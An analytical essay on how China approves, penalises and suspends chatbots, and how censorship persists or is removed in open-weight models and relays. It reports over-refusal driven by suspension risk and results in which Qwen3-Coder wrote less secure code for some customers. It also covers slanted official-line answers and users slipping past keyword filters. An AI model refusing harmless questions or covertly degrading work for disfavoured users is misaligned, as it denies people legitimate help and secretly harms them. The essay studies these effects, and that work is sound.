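Observers disagree about how much of a burden the approval process is. The *Wall Street Journal* warned in 2024 that political controls could weigh down Chinese AI companies. The main argument for this view is that a small company may have to wait months to earn any money from a public chatbot and, if it fails the review, may have to guess what to fix. According to Bit Wise, some companies might focus on business customers instead, or launch abroad while they wait.

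Even the two months that Beijing reports is a long time for this industry. Moonshot followed K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with K2.5, K2.6 and K3 within about a year. If each of these versions had needed a two-month review, the company would have spent half the year waiting. If officials treated some of them as updates that Moonshot could assess itself, the delay would have been much shorter. The delay therefore depends heavily on what counts as an important update, which is only vaguely defined.

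The published tests take little work. If a person takes one minute to judge an answer, the manual samples of 1,000, 300 and 300 take about 27 hours, and software can check the other 1,000. Writing and updating the question banks takes more work, and the provider also has to pay for keyword lists, monitors and further training. Large companies already employ many people to censor social media and can reuse some of that work. Start-ups have no such staff, so the burden probably falls more heavily on small companies.

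The authorities have also made some concessions. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' costs. An early version of the standard required anyone building a service on another company's model to use one that had completed filing, but the May 2024 draft dropped this clause. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy (2025) describes 2022 to early 2025 as a period in which Beijing loosened restrictions to help the economy grow. But that description covers AI policy as a whole, and the CAC introduced its tests for chatbots during the same period.

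People familiar with the government's thinking told Woo that officials feared too much regulation would leave China behind the United States. Woo also notes that Chinese models score well in international rankings, including for coding, which is good evidence that the rules have not stopped companies from building capable models. The rankings are weaker evidence about the burden of approval, because developers can train a model and release it abroad before they have permission to offer it at home, and coding rankings don't measure how often a chatbot refuses a harmless question about politics.

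The growth in filings is also incomplete evidence. Providers completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025, so the process doesn't keep most determined companies out. But the count excludes companies that gave up or never applied, and the CAC doesn't publish how long successful applicants waited. The best-supported view is that large companies can manage the process, but its effect on small ones is largely unmeasured.

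## Suspending a service until it complies

Under the Interim Measures, a provider must still act on forbidden answers after its chatbot is approved, and the authorities can suspend the service in some circumstances. It is a stronger claim that regulators keep a chatbot offline until it complies reliably, and this has to be checked against both the rules and what has happened to particular services.

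### From a forbidden answer to a suspension

The Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures set out these steps:

1. The provider promptly stops generating and transmitting the illegal content, and removes it.
2. It corrects the fault through measures such as further training of the model.
3. It reports the matter to the authorities. Users can also complain to them directly.
4. The authorities can inspect the service and require the provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms.
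5. If the provider has broken the rules, the authorities punish it under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws contain no penalty, they issue a warning, circulate a criticism and order rectification, which means correcting the fault by a deadline.
6. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they order it to suspend the service.

A forbidden answer therefore doesn't automatically lead to a suspension. The Measures don't define "serious", so a single insult to Xi Jinping might qualify. They also don't specify what a provider must show before it can resume, and they don't set a pass mark or a minimum period offline.

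### The deadline that regulators dropped

The CAC's first version was stricter about repeated failures. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated the draft that the agency published for comment in April 2023. It differs from the final text in several ways:

| | April 2023 draft | Final Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
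| Correcting a forbidden output | Filter it, and prevent it from recurring through methods such as retraining | Stop and remove it, correct the fault through measures such as retraining, and report it |
| Deadline for retraining | Three months | None, though officials can set one when they order rectification |
| Harshest order where no other law applies | Suspension or termination | Suspension |
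| Fine where no other law applies | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The draft's requirement was hard to meet. The law firm Han Kun (2023) warned in May that providers might struggle to trace a forbidden output to its origin and to retrain the model to prevent the output from recurring. The draft also didn't specify whether the ban on recurrence covered only the exact sentence or every sentence that made the same point.

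The final text requires the provider to act but no longer to guarantee the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) lists the dropped deadline among several duties that the CAC toned down. Han Kun saw "greater tolerance for immature generative AI services" in the revised rules, and the accounting firm PwC read the new penalties as a preference for guiding companies to correct faults first. This counts against the claim that services must comply reliably, because the regulators removed the draft requirement that came closest to making that a legal duty.

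### Penalties since January 2026

The Measures contain no fines of their own, but the Cybersecurity Law does, and amendments in force since 1 January 2026 have raised them. Under Article 69, in the translation by CSET, the penalties for failing to deal with prohibited information are:

| Situation | Fine for the company (yuan) | Fine for the people responsible (yuan) | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
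| The company fails to stop or delete the information, keep records or report it | 50,000–500,000, at the authorities' discretion | None | Rectification, a warning and a notice of criticism |
| It refuses to correct the fault, or the circumstances are serious | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 | The authorities may suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke its licence |
| The effects are exceptionally severe | 2 million–10 million | 200,000–1 million | The authorities order suspension, closure or revocation |

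The maximum fine for a company used to be 500,000 yuan, according to Mondaq's *Key amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law*. The new maximum is about $1.4 million, as converted in Jiang's (2025) *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision*. That is a small sum for Alibaba or ByteDance, but it could ruin a start-up. Although the CAC dropped termination from the Interim Measures, the authorities can still close a service permanently under the Cybersecurity Law.

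Article 69 punishes a company for failing to act on prohibited information, not simply because the information appeared. The duties to act come from Articles 49 and 52. Article 49 requires companies to deal with prohibited material that their users publish, which fits a social media post better than a chatbot's answer. Article 52 is broader and covers any prohibited information that officials find and tell a company to stop.

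The law also allows reduced or waived penalties. According to Mondaq, prompt correction can help a company qualify for leniency, as can records showing that it took precautions. A provider that catches a forbidden answer quickly, reports it and documents the repair therefore has a good argument for a lighter penalty or none.

"Suspension of operations for rectification" is one of several possible penalties in Article 69. It comes close to the claim that services stay down until they comply, but the law does not specify how reliable a service must be before the suspension ends.

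### ChatYuan

The best-known suspension, of the chatbot ChatYuan, happened before the Interim Measures existed. ChatYuan came from Yuanyu Intelligent, a Hangzhou start-up that promoted it as a Chinese rival to ChatGPT. People used it through a mini-program, a small app that runs inside Tencent's messaging service WeChat.

Users soon began sharing screenshots of ChatYuan's answers. One called Russia's military action in Ukraine a war of aggression, which contradicted the Chinese government's position. Another listed weak investment, a housing bubble, pollution and pressure on jobs among China's economic problems, and concluded that the outlook was not optimistic.

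ChatYuan had some political controls. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023) reports that when a user asked for its opinion of Xi Jinping, the service replied that the question contained terms that broke the rules. But Taiwan News described a screenshot in which ChatYuan, asked about Xi's leadership, called him "a great leader, a reformist". The company may have added a filter between the two exchanges, or the filter may have caught only one wording. The filter also missed a reworked slogan from the protests against China's Covid restrictions. When asked to complete "Say no to PCR tests, say yes to what?", ChatYuan suggested saying yes to the virus.

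The service then went offline with a notice that cited a "suspected violation of laws and regulations", according to TheLowDown's *The strange demise of China ChatGPT's competitor*. A later notice attributed the interruption to system maintenance and promised that the service would soon be back.

The sources give different dates for ChatYuan's launch and suspension. Global Voices reports that ChatYuan launched on 3 February 2023 and displayed the violation notice six days later, on 9 February. Taiwan News gives the same launch date but puts the suspension three days after launch, as does Asia Business Daily's *Between Technological Competition and Information Censorship... AI Chatbot Dilemma Facing China*. Feng's *Chinese tech firms take heed of country's strict online moderation* dates the launch to January. The company might have released an early version in January and promoted it more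 widely on 3 February. Of these sources, only Global Voices gives a calendar date for the notice, so 9 February seems the safest date to use.

It is also unclear who suspended the service. The South China Morning Post reported that WeChat users that month found another mini-program, ChatGPTRobot, suspended for "violating relevant laws and regulations". The similar wording suggests that both notices were standard WeChat messages and that Tencent carried out the suspensions. Tencent could have acted on an official order or on its own judgment.

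The reason is uncertain too. Most observers blamed the screenshots, and the timing supports that explanation, but the notice did not cite a particular answer. ChatGPTRobot's offence may simply have been giving people access to ChatGPT. Asia Business Daily, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported that the authorities had told Tencent and other companies not to offer ChatGPT and wanted advance notice of similar services. ChatYuan could have broken the rule on advance notice regardless of what it wrote about Ukraine.

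Yuanyu's founder, Xu Liang, told Feng that the interruption was for maintenance. He expected the service to resume the following week, on 13 February according to a report cited by Taiwan News. Xu said the company would bring in human moderators and was updating the product and its engine. ChatYuan already filtered certain keywords, but Xu thought it needed "more layers of filtering". If his expectation was realistic, extra filters and some moderators would have been enough for the service to return, even though none of these measures would have made the model's answers reliable.

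None of these reports confirms that ChatYuan returned. An Asia Business Daily article published on or after 24 February mentions the suspension but no resumption. This is weak evidence that the service was still down, since the article is mainly about other companies.

Xu also told the *Washington Post* that Baidu's Ernie Bot would probably be suspended soon after its launch. Baidu instead obtained government approval and opened it to the public that August.

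### Tencent's chatbots in 2017

In 2017, Tencent withdrew two chatbots from group chats on its messaging service QQ over their political answers. They were BabyQ, from the Beijing company Turing Robot, and Microsoft's XiaoBing. Both predate today's large language models but caused a similar problem.

When a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party", BabyQ asked why it should wish a long life to such a corrupt regime. When asked whether it loved the Party, it said no. XiaoBing told a user that its "Chinese dream" was to go to America, a play on one of Xi's slogans.

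Tencent removed both chatbots. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party*, the company said that outside firms provided them and that it would resume the services "after improvements". The report also mentions, but does not confirm, online rumours that the police had called in BabyQ's programmers for questioning.

Turing Robot kept a version of BabyQ on its own website, and journalists who tested it got different results. An article from *The Register*, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports that the chatbot still answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Party. SBS's *Chinese chatbots pulled after going rogue* reports that when Reuters tried it, BabyQ suggested changing the topic and deflected other political questions. Turing Robot may have patched the chatbot between the two tests, or its answers may have been inconsistent.

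Of these cases, Tencent's statement is the closest to an explicit promise that a service would stay down until someone fixed it. But the statement came from a company rather than a regulator, and it didn't define the improvements.

### Services without permission

In most later cases where a service had to stop, the stated reason was that the operator lacked permission to offer it. Ablove and colleagues name two websites, "Lingxiang Zhiwen AI" and "Chongqing Sentinel Expansion Fans", that the authorities reportedly ordered to stop operating in July 2023 for not meeting legal requirements. Their source is a collection of cases on the Chinese news portal Sohu. If the date is right, the authorities must have relied on older rules, because the Interim Measures were not yet in force.

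App stores were enforcing those older rules at the same time. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT, according to Han Kun. The store told developers that their apps lacked the licences to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry. IFEX, a network of free expression groups, reports that Apple removed more than 100 such apps on 1 August, which is probably the same event. To have their apps restored, developers had to obtain the licences, but the store did not ask them in its message to correct any answers.

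In 2024 the CAC's office in Chongqing, a city in south-western China, summoned a small company that ran more than ten websites. Tech Edition reports that the company had offered ChatGPT without a safety assessment. The officials told it to disable access immediately, according to the Chiang Rai Times. The company had no approval to offer the model, so improving ChatGPT's answers would not have satisfied them.

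App stores and messaging services have their own reasons to act before a regulator does. Under Article 50 of the current Cybersecurity Law, a company that distributes apps must stop serving developers when it knows their apps contain prohibited information. If it doesn't, it faces the same fines as the developers. Tencent or Apple could lose more by keeping one small chatbot than the little they would lose by removing it.

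### Penalties for forbidden output

Two cases from Chongqing are more useful for testing the claim, because officials there punished operators for what an AI system had written.

The first case dates from the same 2024 campaign. The operators of an AI writing site, a gaming site and a legal services site had failed to censor illegal AI-generated information. The Chiang Rai Times reports that they received "administrative punishment", a term that can mean anything from a warning to closure. The sites may have gone offline, but the report doesn't confirm that they did.

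The 2025 case is clearer. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) summarises an official statement about a platform in Chongqing's Rongchang district. The operator had not set up the required systems for security and content moderation, and the site's AI chat function had generated prohibited material. The regulators cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures, ordered the operator to fix the problems by a deadline, and formally warned the staff responsible. They also told the company to improve its technical safeguards, but the summary doesn't mention a suspension.

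This provider had broken the content rules and lacked basic controls, and regulators gave it a deadline and a warning. If they routinely kept services offline until they complied, they would likely have done so here.

Chongqing probably isn't typical. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* describes a regular enforcement update in which the city's regulators reported penalising four AI providers. Other cities may punish as many companies but publicise fewer of the penalties.

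### The end of custom companions

The largest withdrawals so far had little to do with political speech. In June and July 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance removed a whole function from three of China's biggest chatbots. The function let users create or customise personas as companions, tutors or role-playing characters. Tencent removed it from Yuanbao in June. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba planned to disable humanlike and user-created agents in Qwen on 10 July and the remaining agent functions by 15 July. ByteDance set 15 July as the date for the removal from Doubao.

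The CAC's new rules on companion chatbots took effect that day. Ma and Zhang (2026) explain in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that the rules require platforms to prevent addiction, verify the identity of minors and review content rigorously. The rules mention national security, and content review would include politics, but ordinary question-answering chatbots are exempt.

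The companies made these decisions themselves, and neither report describes an order to close the function. ByteDance attributed the change to "product adjustment", and an industry observer told Ma and Zhang that the companies might also be cutting investment in features that earned little. The new rules are still the most likely cause, given the timing.

Vague wording may have added to their caution. When the CAC published a draft in December 2025, Han Kun noted that the rules depended on the phrase "emotional interaction", which might need further clarification. A company with millions of user-made personas would find it much easier to remove them all than to decide which ones met that description.

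Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance announced conditions for bringing the personas back. ByteDance planned to delete the related data on 15 October, which suggests a permanent withdrawal more than a pause for repairs. The main chatbots stayed online throughout.

Regulators can also act against individual personas. On 26 June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 personas that broke the rules, including some that facilitated sports gambling. The platforms that hosted them continued to operate.

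### Do services stay down until they comply?

The table compares the cases.

| Case | Who acted | Stated reason | Outcome or way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyQ and XiaoBing, 2017 | Tencent | Services needed adjustment | Return promised "after improvements" but not confirmed |
| ChatYuan, February 2023 | Probably Tencent, possibly under orders | Suspected violation, later maintenance | Return expected within days but not confirmed |
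| Two websites, July 2023 | The authorities, reportedly | Legal requirements not met | Ordered to cease operating |
| ChatGPT apps, July–August 2023 | App store | No licence | Obtain the licences |
| Chongqing company, 2024 | Local CAC office | ChatGPT offered without an assessment | Told to disable access |
| Three Chongqing websites, 2024 | Local CAC office | Illegal AI-generated content | Unspecified punishment |
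| Rongchang platform, 2025 | Chongqing regulators | Prohibited output and missing controls | Deadline and warning, no suspension mentioned |
| Personas, June–July 2026 | Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance | Product adjustment (ByteDance) | No return announced |

In none of these cases is a regulator known to have suspended a chatbot over a forbidden answer, tested the repaired version and then let it return. A regulator may have suspended ChatYuan over a forbidden answer, but it is not certain that the screenshots were the cause or that the authorities were behind the notice.

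The services still online are stronger evidence against reading the claim literally. DeepSeek was still generating answers and then deleting them in November 2026, almost two years after users first noticed this. If regulators suspended every chatbot until it reliably avoided forbidden output, DeepSeek and the other four services that Ablove and colleagues tested would probably be offline.

The claim is more accurate for services that have not been approved. A website that offers ChatGPT without permission has to stop, and a new chatbot has to stay off the market until it passes the CAC's tests, although the tests allow some failures.

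Some suspensions may never become public, because officials can phone a large company and the company can present the interruption as maintenance, as ChatYuan's developer did. The published cases therefore don't rule out that regulators suspend services until they comply, though they show that regulators have used milder measures, including in the best-documented case of forbidden output.

### What suspension can guarantee

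Suspension still gives a regulator something that a patch can't. Let *N* be the number of questions that users ask about a subject each day, *f* the share that would produce a forbidden answer without a patch, and *e* the share of those answers that a patch stops. The number that still get through is

*N* × *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose users ask a chatbot 10,000 questions a day about a new scandal, and 1 per cent would produce forbidden answers. A patch that stops 90 per cent of these answers leaves ten a day, and one that stops only half leaves 50. The regulator doesn't know which patch it has, because both might work perfectly on the questions officials try. Suspending the service reduces the number of questions to zero, so the rate of forbidden answers and the effectiveness of the patch no longer matter. Officials can confirm that the service is suspended by opening the app.

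Suspending a chatbot stops it from giving forbidden answers only while it is offline. Meanwhile, users can move to another service, and the screenshots that prompted the suspension can still circulate. Once the chatbot is back online, preventing forbidden answers again depends on the patch, so a regulator that tolerated no failures could never lift the suspension.

A suspension is therefore more useful for pressuring a company and giving it time to add filters than for repairing a model. It can also keep a chatbot offline during a scandal or a Party congress.

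The threat of suspension is probably more credible against a small company. Shutting down ChatYuan inconvenienced a start-up and its users, but shutting down Doubao or Qwen would disrupt many businesses and people when the government wants the country to adopt AI. The public cases fit this explanation because small operators lost whole services, while the large companies lost a feature.

### Why the threat encourages over-refusal

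Providers already have a reason to block too many questions, because giving a forbidden answer hurts them far more than refusing a harmless question does. The threat of suspension makes that difference larger.

A service that earns 1 million yuan a day would lose 30 million yuan in a 30-day suspension, three times the maximum fine, not counting the users who never come back. If one forbidden answer in 10,000 led to such a suspension, each forbidden answer would cost the provider 3,000 yuan on average. If blocking a harmless answer costs 0.1 yuan in lost goodwill, the provider would lose less by blocking any answer with more than about a one in 30,000 chance of being forbidden.

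If the only penalty were a fine of 500,000 yuan, with the same probability, the average cost would fall to 50 yuan, and the provider could let answers through unless the chance exceeded about one in 500. These figures are invented, but they show how even a small chance of suspension can make a sensible company far stricter. The effect is stronger if the company doesn't know what would trigger a suspension, as with ChatYuan, whose notice gave no specific reason.

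The penalties are also one-sided. The national standard limits how many permitted questions a model may refuse in testing, but none of the cases above involved a provider punished for refusing too much. The companies that withdrew personas were cautious enough to remove harmless tutors along with the companions that worried regulators.

The risk of suspension gives every provider a reason to over-refuse, but a chatbot that refuses too often loses users to its competitors. The leniency provisions in the Cybersecurity Law also reward a provider for responding quickly and keeping good records, which it can do without refusing more questions. Providers react differently to the same threat, as the wide gap between Baidu's and Doubao's blocking rates suggests. How much a provider over-refuses also depends on how well its model and filters distinguish permitted questions from forbidden ones.

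## Downloaded models, which a regulator cannot suspend

A regulator can suspend a chatbot because all its users depend on the provider's servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model without the developer. If the developer deletes the files from its page, existing copies still work, and so do the modified versions other people have made.

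A downloaded model runs without the filters on the provider's servers, so nothing outside the model stops a question or deletes an answer. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was therefore much more open as a download than on the company's website. But the effects of training remain, because they are in the weights, and DeepSeek's R1 gave the official position even without DeepSeek's filters.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads and that American companies such as Airbnb and Uber used it. The number of users must be far smaller, since one company's servers may download the same file many times. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The report's foreword compares the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and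 ZTE, which the United States is taking years and billions of dollars to remove. Downloaded models would be harder to remove than network equipment, which is in known places, because neither the US nor the Chinese government could find every copy.

Hardware limits how many people can run a model themselves. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which a good home computer can handle. The largest models need data-centre chips. Most people will probably keep using online services, which regulators can still suspend.

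### What the Interim Measures cover

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer that only publishes weights seems to be exempt, because the weights generate nothing until someone runs them. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports finding no provision specifically on publishing weights. The CAC could argue that a download open to everyone in China is itself a public service, but its approval procedure would be hard to apply because the developer would have no filtered test account to hand over, no monitors and no users to suspend.

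The rules apply once someone uses the weights to offer a service to the public, so they don't cover a person who runs Qwen at home. A start-up that puts the same weights into an app for Chinese users becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, and would have little hope of getting an uncensored version approved. Uncensored versions in mainland China are therefore largely confined to private use and research.

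Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish weights and also run services in China, which gives the CAC some leverage over what they publish. Running those services may also explain why their published models are censored, when the Measures don't seem to require it. Officials also test models without their filters, so the companies have to train some censorship into the weights. Preparing a second, uncensored version would cost extra and might attract unwelcome attention.

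One DeepSeek update made the model stricter even without filters. According to the China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), data from the non-profit SpeechMap showed that R1-0528, released in May 2025, was DeepSeek's most tightly controlled model up to then. It consistently answered sensitive questions about China with standard government wording.

The Chinese state may also have reasons to tolerate weights that it can't recall. The House Homeland Security Committee describes their release as a strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The committee is hardly neutral, but Colville and colleagues also discuss how China promotes open source as part of its AI policy.

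### Tests of Qwen

Research covered by CBS News found that Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Researchers using special techniques could still recover most of the facts about subjects such as Tiananmen from Qwen3-32B, so CBS's description of Qwen as a model that "has no memory of Tiananmen Square" is probably wrong.

Two companies published more detailed figures later in October. Interpretic AI tested Qwen3.8-27B, and Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model for programmers. Both companies publish modified versions of these models with much of the censorship removed, so they have an interest in showing a large improvement. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no independent replication of their figures by 1 November.

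| | Interpretic AI | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, from Pan and Xu's set | 500 questions written by the company |
| What counted | Censored answers | Censorship, bias or propaganda |
| Original model | 98 answers (86.7%) | 46.6% |
| Modified model | 4 answers (3.5%) | 4.0% |

Interpretic used another language model to judge the answers, but did not name the model or say whether a person had checked any of its judgments. It described its modification only as a "targeted weight edit" and published no paper or code. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it tested the edit on the same questions it had used to choose it, which would make the result look better than it should. Even if the test questions were new and every judgment was correct, four failures in 113 questions are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9 per cent.

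Interpretic's 86.7 per cent is also not comparable with Pan and Xu's refusal rates, because a judge looking for censorship may count evasive or one-sided answers as well as refusals.

Hirundo's lower starting figure might reflect easier questions, a less censored model or a more lenient judge. Mills (2026), in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models*, reports a much higher figure from Hirundo, with censorship or bias in nearly nine in ten answers on sensitive geopolitical subjects, but doesn't identify the Qwen model tested. Because these results differ so much, no single percentage can describe how censored Qwen is.

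Hirundo also tested whether the customer's identity affected the security of the programs Qwen3-Coder wrote, as CrowdStrike had done with R1. It asked the model to write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence about who it was for. At least one standard attack succeeded against 70 per cent of the programs for a US defence contractor, compared with 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a neutral customer.

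Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But the company chose the task with the clearest gap from a sample of 11, so the results probably exaggerate the usual effect. Hirundo also acknowledges that it cannot tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

### The US government's figures

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has no modified models to promote, although its findings serve a government that competes with China. Its main measure is the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. A model that refused to answer would presumably score low, so the measure is better at detecting slanted answers than refusals.

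CAISI first published such results in September 2025, for three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that these models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

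Kimi K2 Thinking later scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, about twice V3.1's score. The two scores can't be used to compare how slanted the models are, because CAISI had expanded its set of questions and talking points between the two tests and warned against comparing the results.

The Kimi results, published in December 2025, appear to be CAISI's latest figures on censorship. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the weights on cloud servers rather than using DeepSeek's service. This setup would have been a good way to test the model without filters, but the published results cover only ability and cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

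It is unclear why newer political results are missing. In August 2026, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to explain press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments. His letter doesn't show that any of those assessments dealt with censorship.

Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports more recent figures from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, whose September 2026 test covered 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in 17 to 41 per cent of cases. In the rest they repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused. These rates look far worse than CAISI's partly because an answer can fail to be balanced without repeating a particular talking point.

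### Removing the censorship

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them, usually through further training. People who try to remove censorship this way face much the same difficulty as the provider that added it, because they cannot test every question users will ask.

In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, the best-known early attempt to remove the censorship from DeepSeek's R1, which it retrained to answer political questions. Compression brought back some refusals in the company's retrained 70B model, and home users often have to compress a large model to run it.

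The answers of downloaded models also vary with wording and language. Willison (2024) describes the developer Leonard Lin's experiments with Alibaba's Qwen 2. When Lin asked about Taiwan's political status, the model answered that Taiwan had never been a country. When he wrote "Tell me about Taiwan", it described a place that had governed itself since 1949, so someone who tested only that prompt would have found nothing to correct.

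Lin also got over 80 per cent fewer refusals in Chinese than in English, but some of the replies were lectures or nationalist propaganda. A developer who counted only refusals could have concluded that the model was less censored in Chinese.

Soon after R1's release, developers were already sharing "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's models. The China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) objected at the time that slanted answers are harder to find than refusals, because they look like ordinary answers. The Party tries to guide opinion as well as censor it, so a model that no longer refuses anything may still give the official account.

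Later evidence supports the objection. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese and foreign models hundreds of politically sensitive questions for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead, so removing their refusals would change little. Some modified versions of Qwen leaned less towards Beijing than the originals, but Ozerov found that the original lean "can still creep out".

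Ozerov's measure counts favourable descriptions of the Chinese government as a lean, even accurate ones, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives false answers. Chinese models can also criticise the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others.

Chinese models also leaned further towards Beijing in Chinese than in English, and telling models that a US company was using them generally reduced the lean. An American company that tested a modified model only in English, and only for use by its own staff, could therefore underestimate how far it would lean towards Beijing for a user in Taiwan.

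Retraining for another purpose can also leave political content in place. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) studied Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained and found that some still gave answers in line with Chinese political correctness. This is weaker evidence about whether deliberate removal works, because the companies may only have wanted a model that worked well in Japanese.

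Hirundo's results are the main evidence on the other side. Its count included bias and propaganda as well as refusals, so if its judge was accurate, the fall to 4.0 per cent means further training can also remove most of the slant, at least on the company's own questions. In the modified model, the code security gaps Hirundo first reported were no longer statistically significant. But in another comparison, the model's programs for the US contractor still differed significantly from those for a neutral customer. Hirundo attributes this to the type of organisation rather than its country.

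At a rate of 4 per cent, a million questions like Hirundo's would still produce 40,000 censored or slanted answers. Someone removing censorship can tolerate these more easily than a Chinese provider can tolerate forbidden answers, because a single forbidden answer can lead to a penalty. A leftover refusal is a nuisance, but the user can ask again in other words. A leftover falsehood is more serious, because the user may believe it.

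### Training another model on the answers

Some companies use a Chinese model only for distillation, which means training another model on its answers. CTGT, a company in San Francisco, distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash to see whether the censorship would carry over, and Albergotti reports that it did not. When asked about the detention camps whose existence the DeepSeek model had disputed, the distilled model answered that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

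CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. The study covered only one teacher model and one student model, and it did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over.

Distillation doesn't always have this result. DeepSeek's 70B model was also a student of R1, and it learned to refuse political questions. The training examples may explain the difference. CTGT designed its student for financial reasoning, so the teacher's answers may have contained little about Chinese politics, whereas DeepSeek may have included R1's refusals. If so, a developer could avoid much of the censorship by choosing the examples carefully, rather than finding and removing it afterwards.

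### Relay services for foreign models

People in China also want to use American models such as Claude and ChatGPT, whose weights are not public. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially serves mainland China, so many users go through relay services, which pass their requests to the companies' servers. Chinese authorities can't change these models or order their developers to censor them, but they can try to restrict access.

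On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence and counter-espionage agency, published a warning about "AI transfer stations". According to a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter about China, the ministry described them as intermediaries that give users access to many domestic and foreign models through one entry point. They are often cheaper than the official services and accept Chinese payment methods. The ministry also said that users can get around restrictions on network access, official authorisation and the transfer of data across borders.

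The ministry's stated concern was security. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), the ministry warned that some operators stored user data without adequate encryption, secretly replaced expensive models with cheap ones, or installed backdoors that could be used to steal accounts. It advised developers to choose authorised platforms.

The notice was a public warning and did not ban relay services. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interpreted it as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from developers to the infrastructure that connects users with models. The notice is weak evidence of a campaign against forbidden political answers, since the security risks are real and many customers want the American models for programming. But closing a relay would also cut its users off from answers that no Chinese provider had filtered.

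A relay service is an easier target than a downloaded model because it needs servers, customers and a way to take payment. The authorities can shut down a relay within their reach without changing the model behind it, much as they can suspend a chatbot without repairing it. But closing relays could become as repetitive as deleting posts, since an operator can open another one under a new name. The authorities can't shut down a copy of Qwen that someone already has on a laptop in the same way, because it can run without an internet connection.

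The June warning does not seem to have ended the trade. In September, Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) described a large network of relays that hid users' identities. Its headline gives 80,000 servers but its summary gives more than 10,800, so the network's size is uncertain. In October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported that the market for access to Claude had grown rapidly, with brokers reselling use of their accounts to customers in China.
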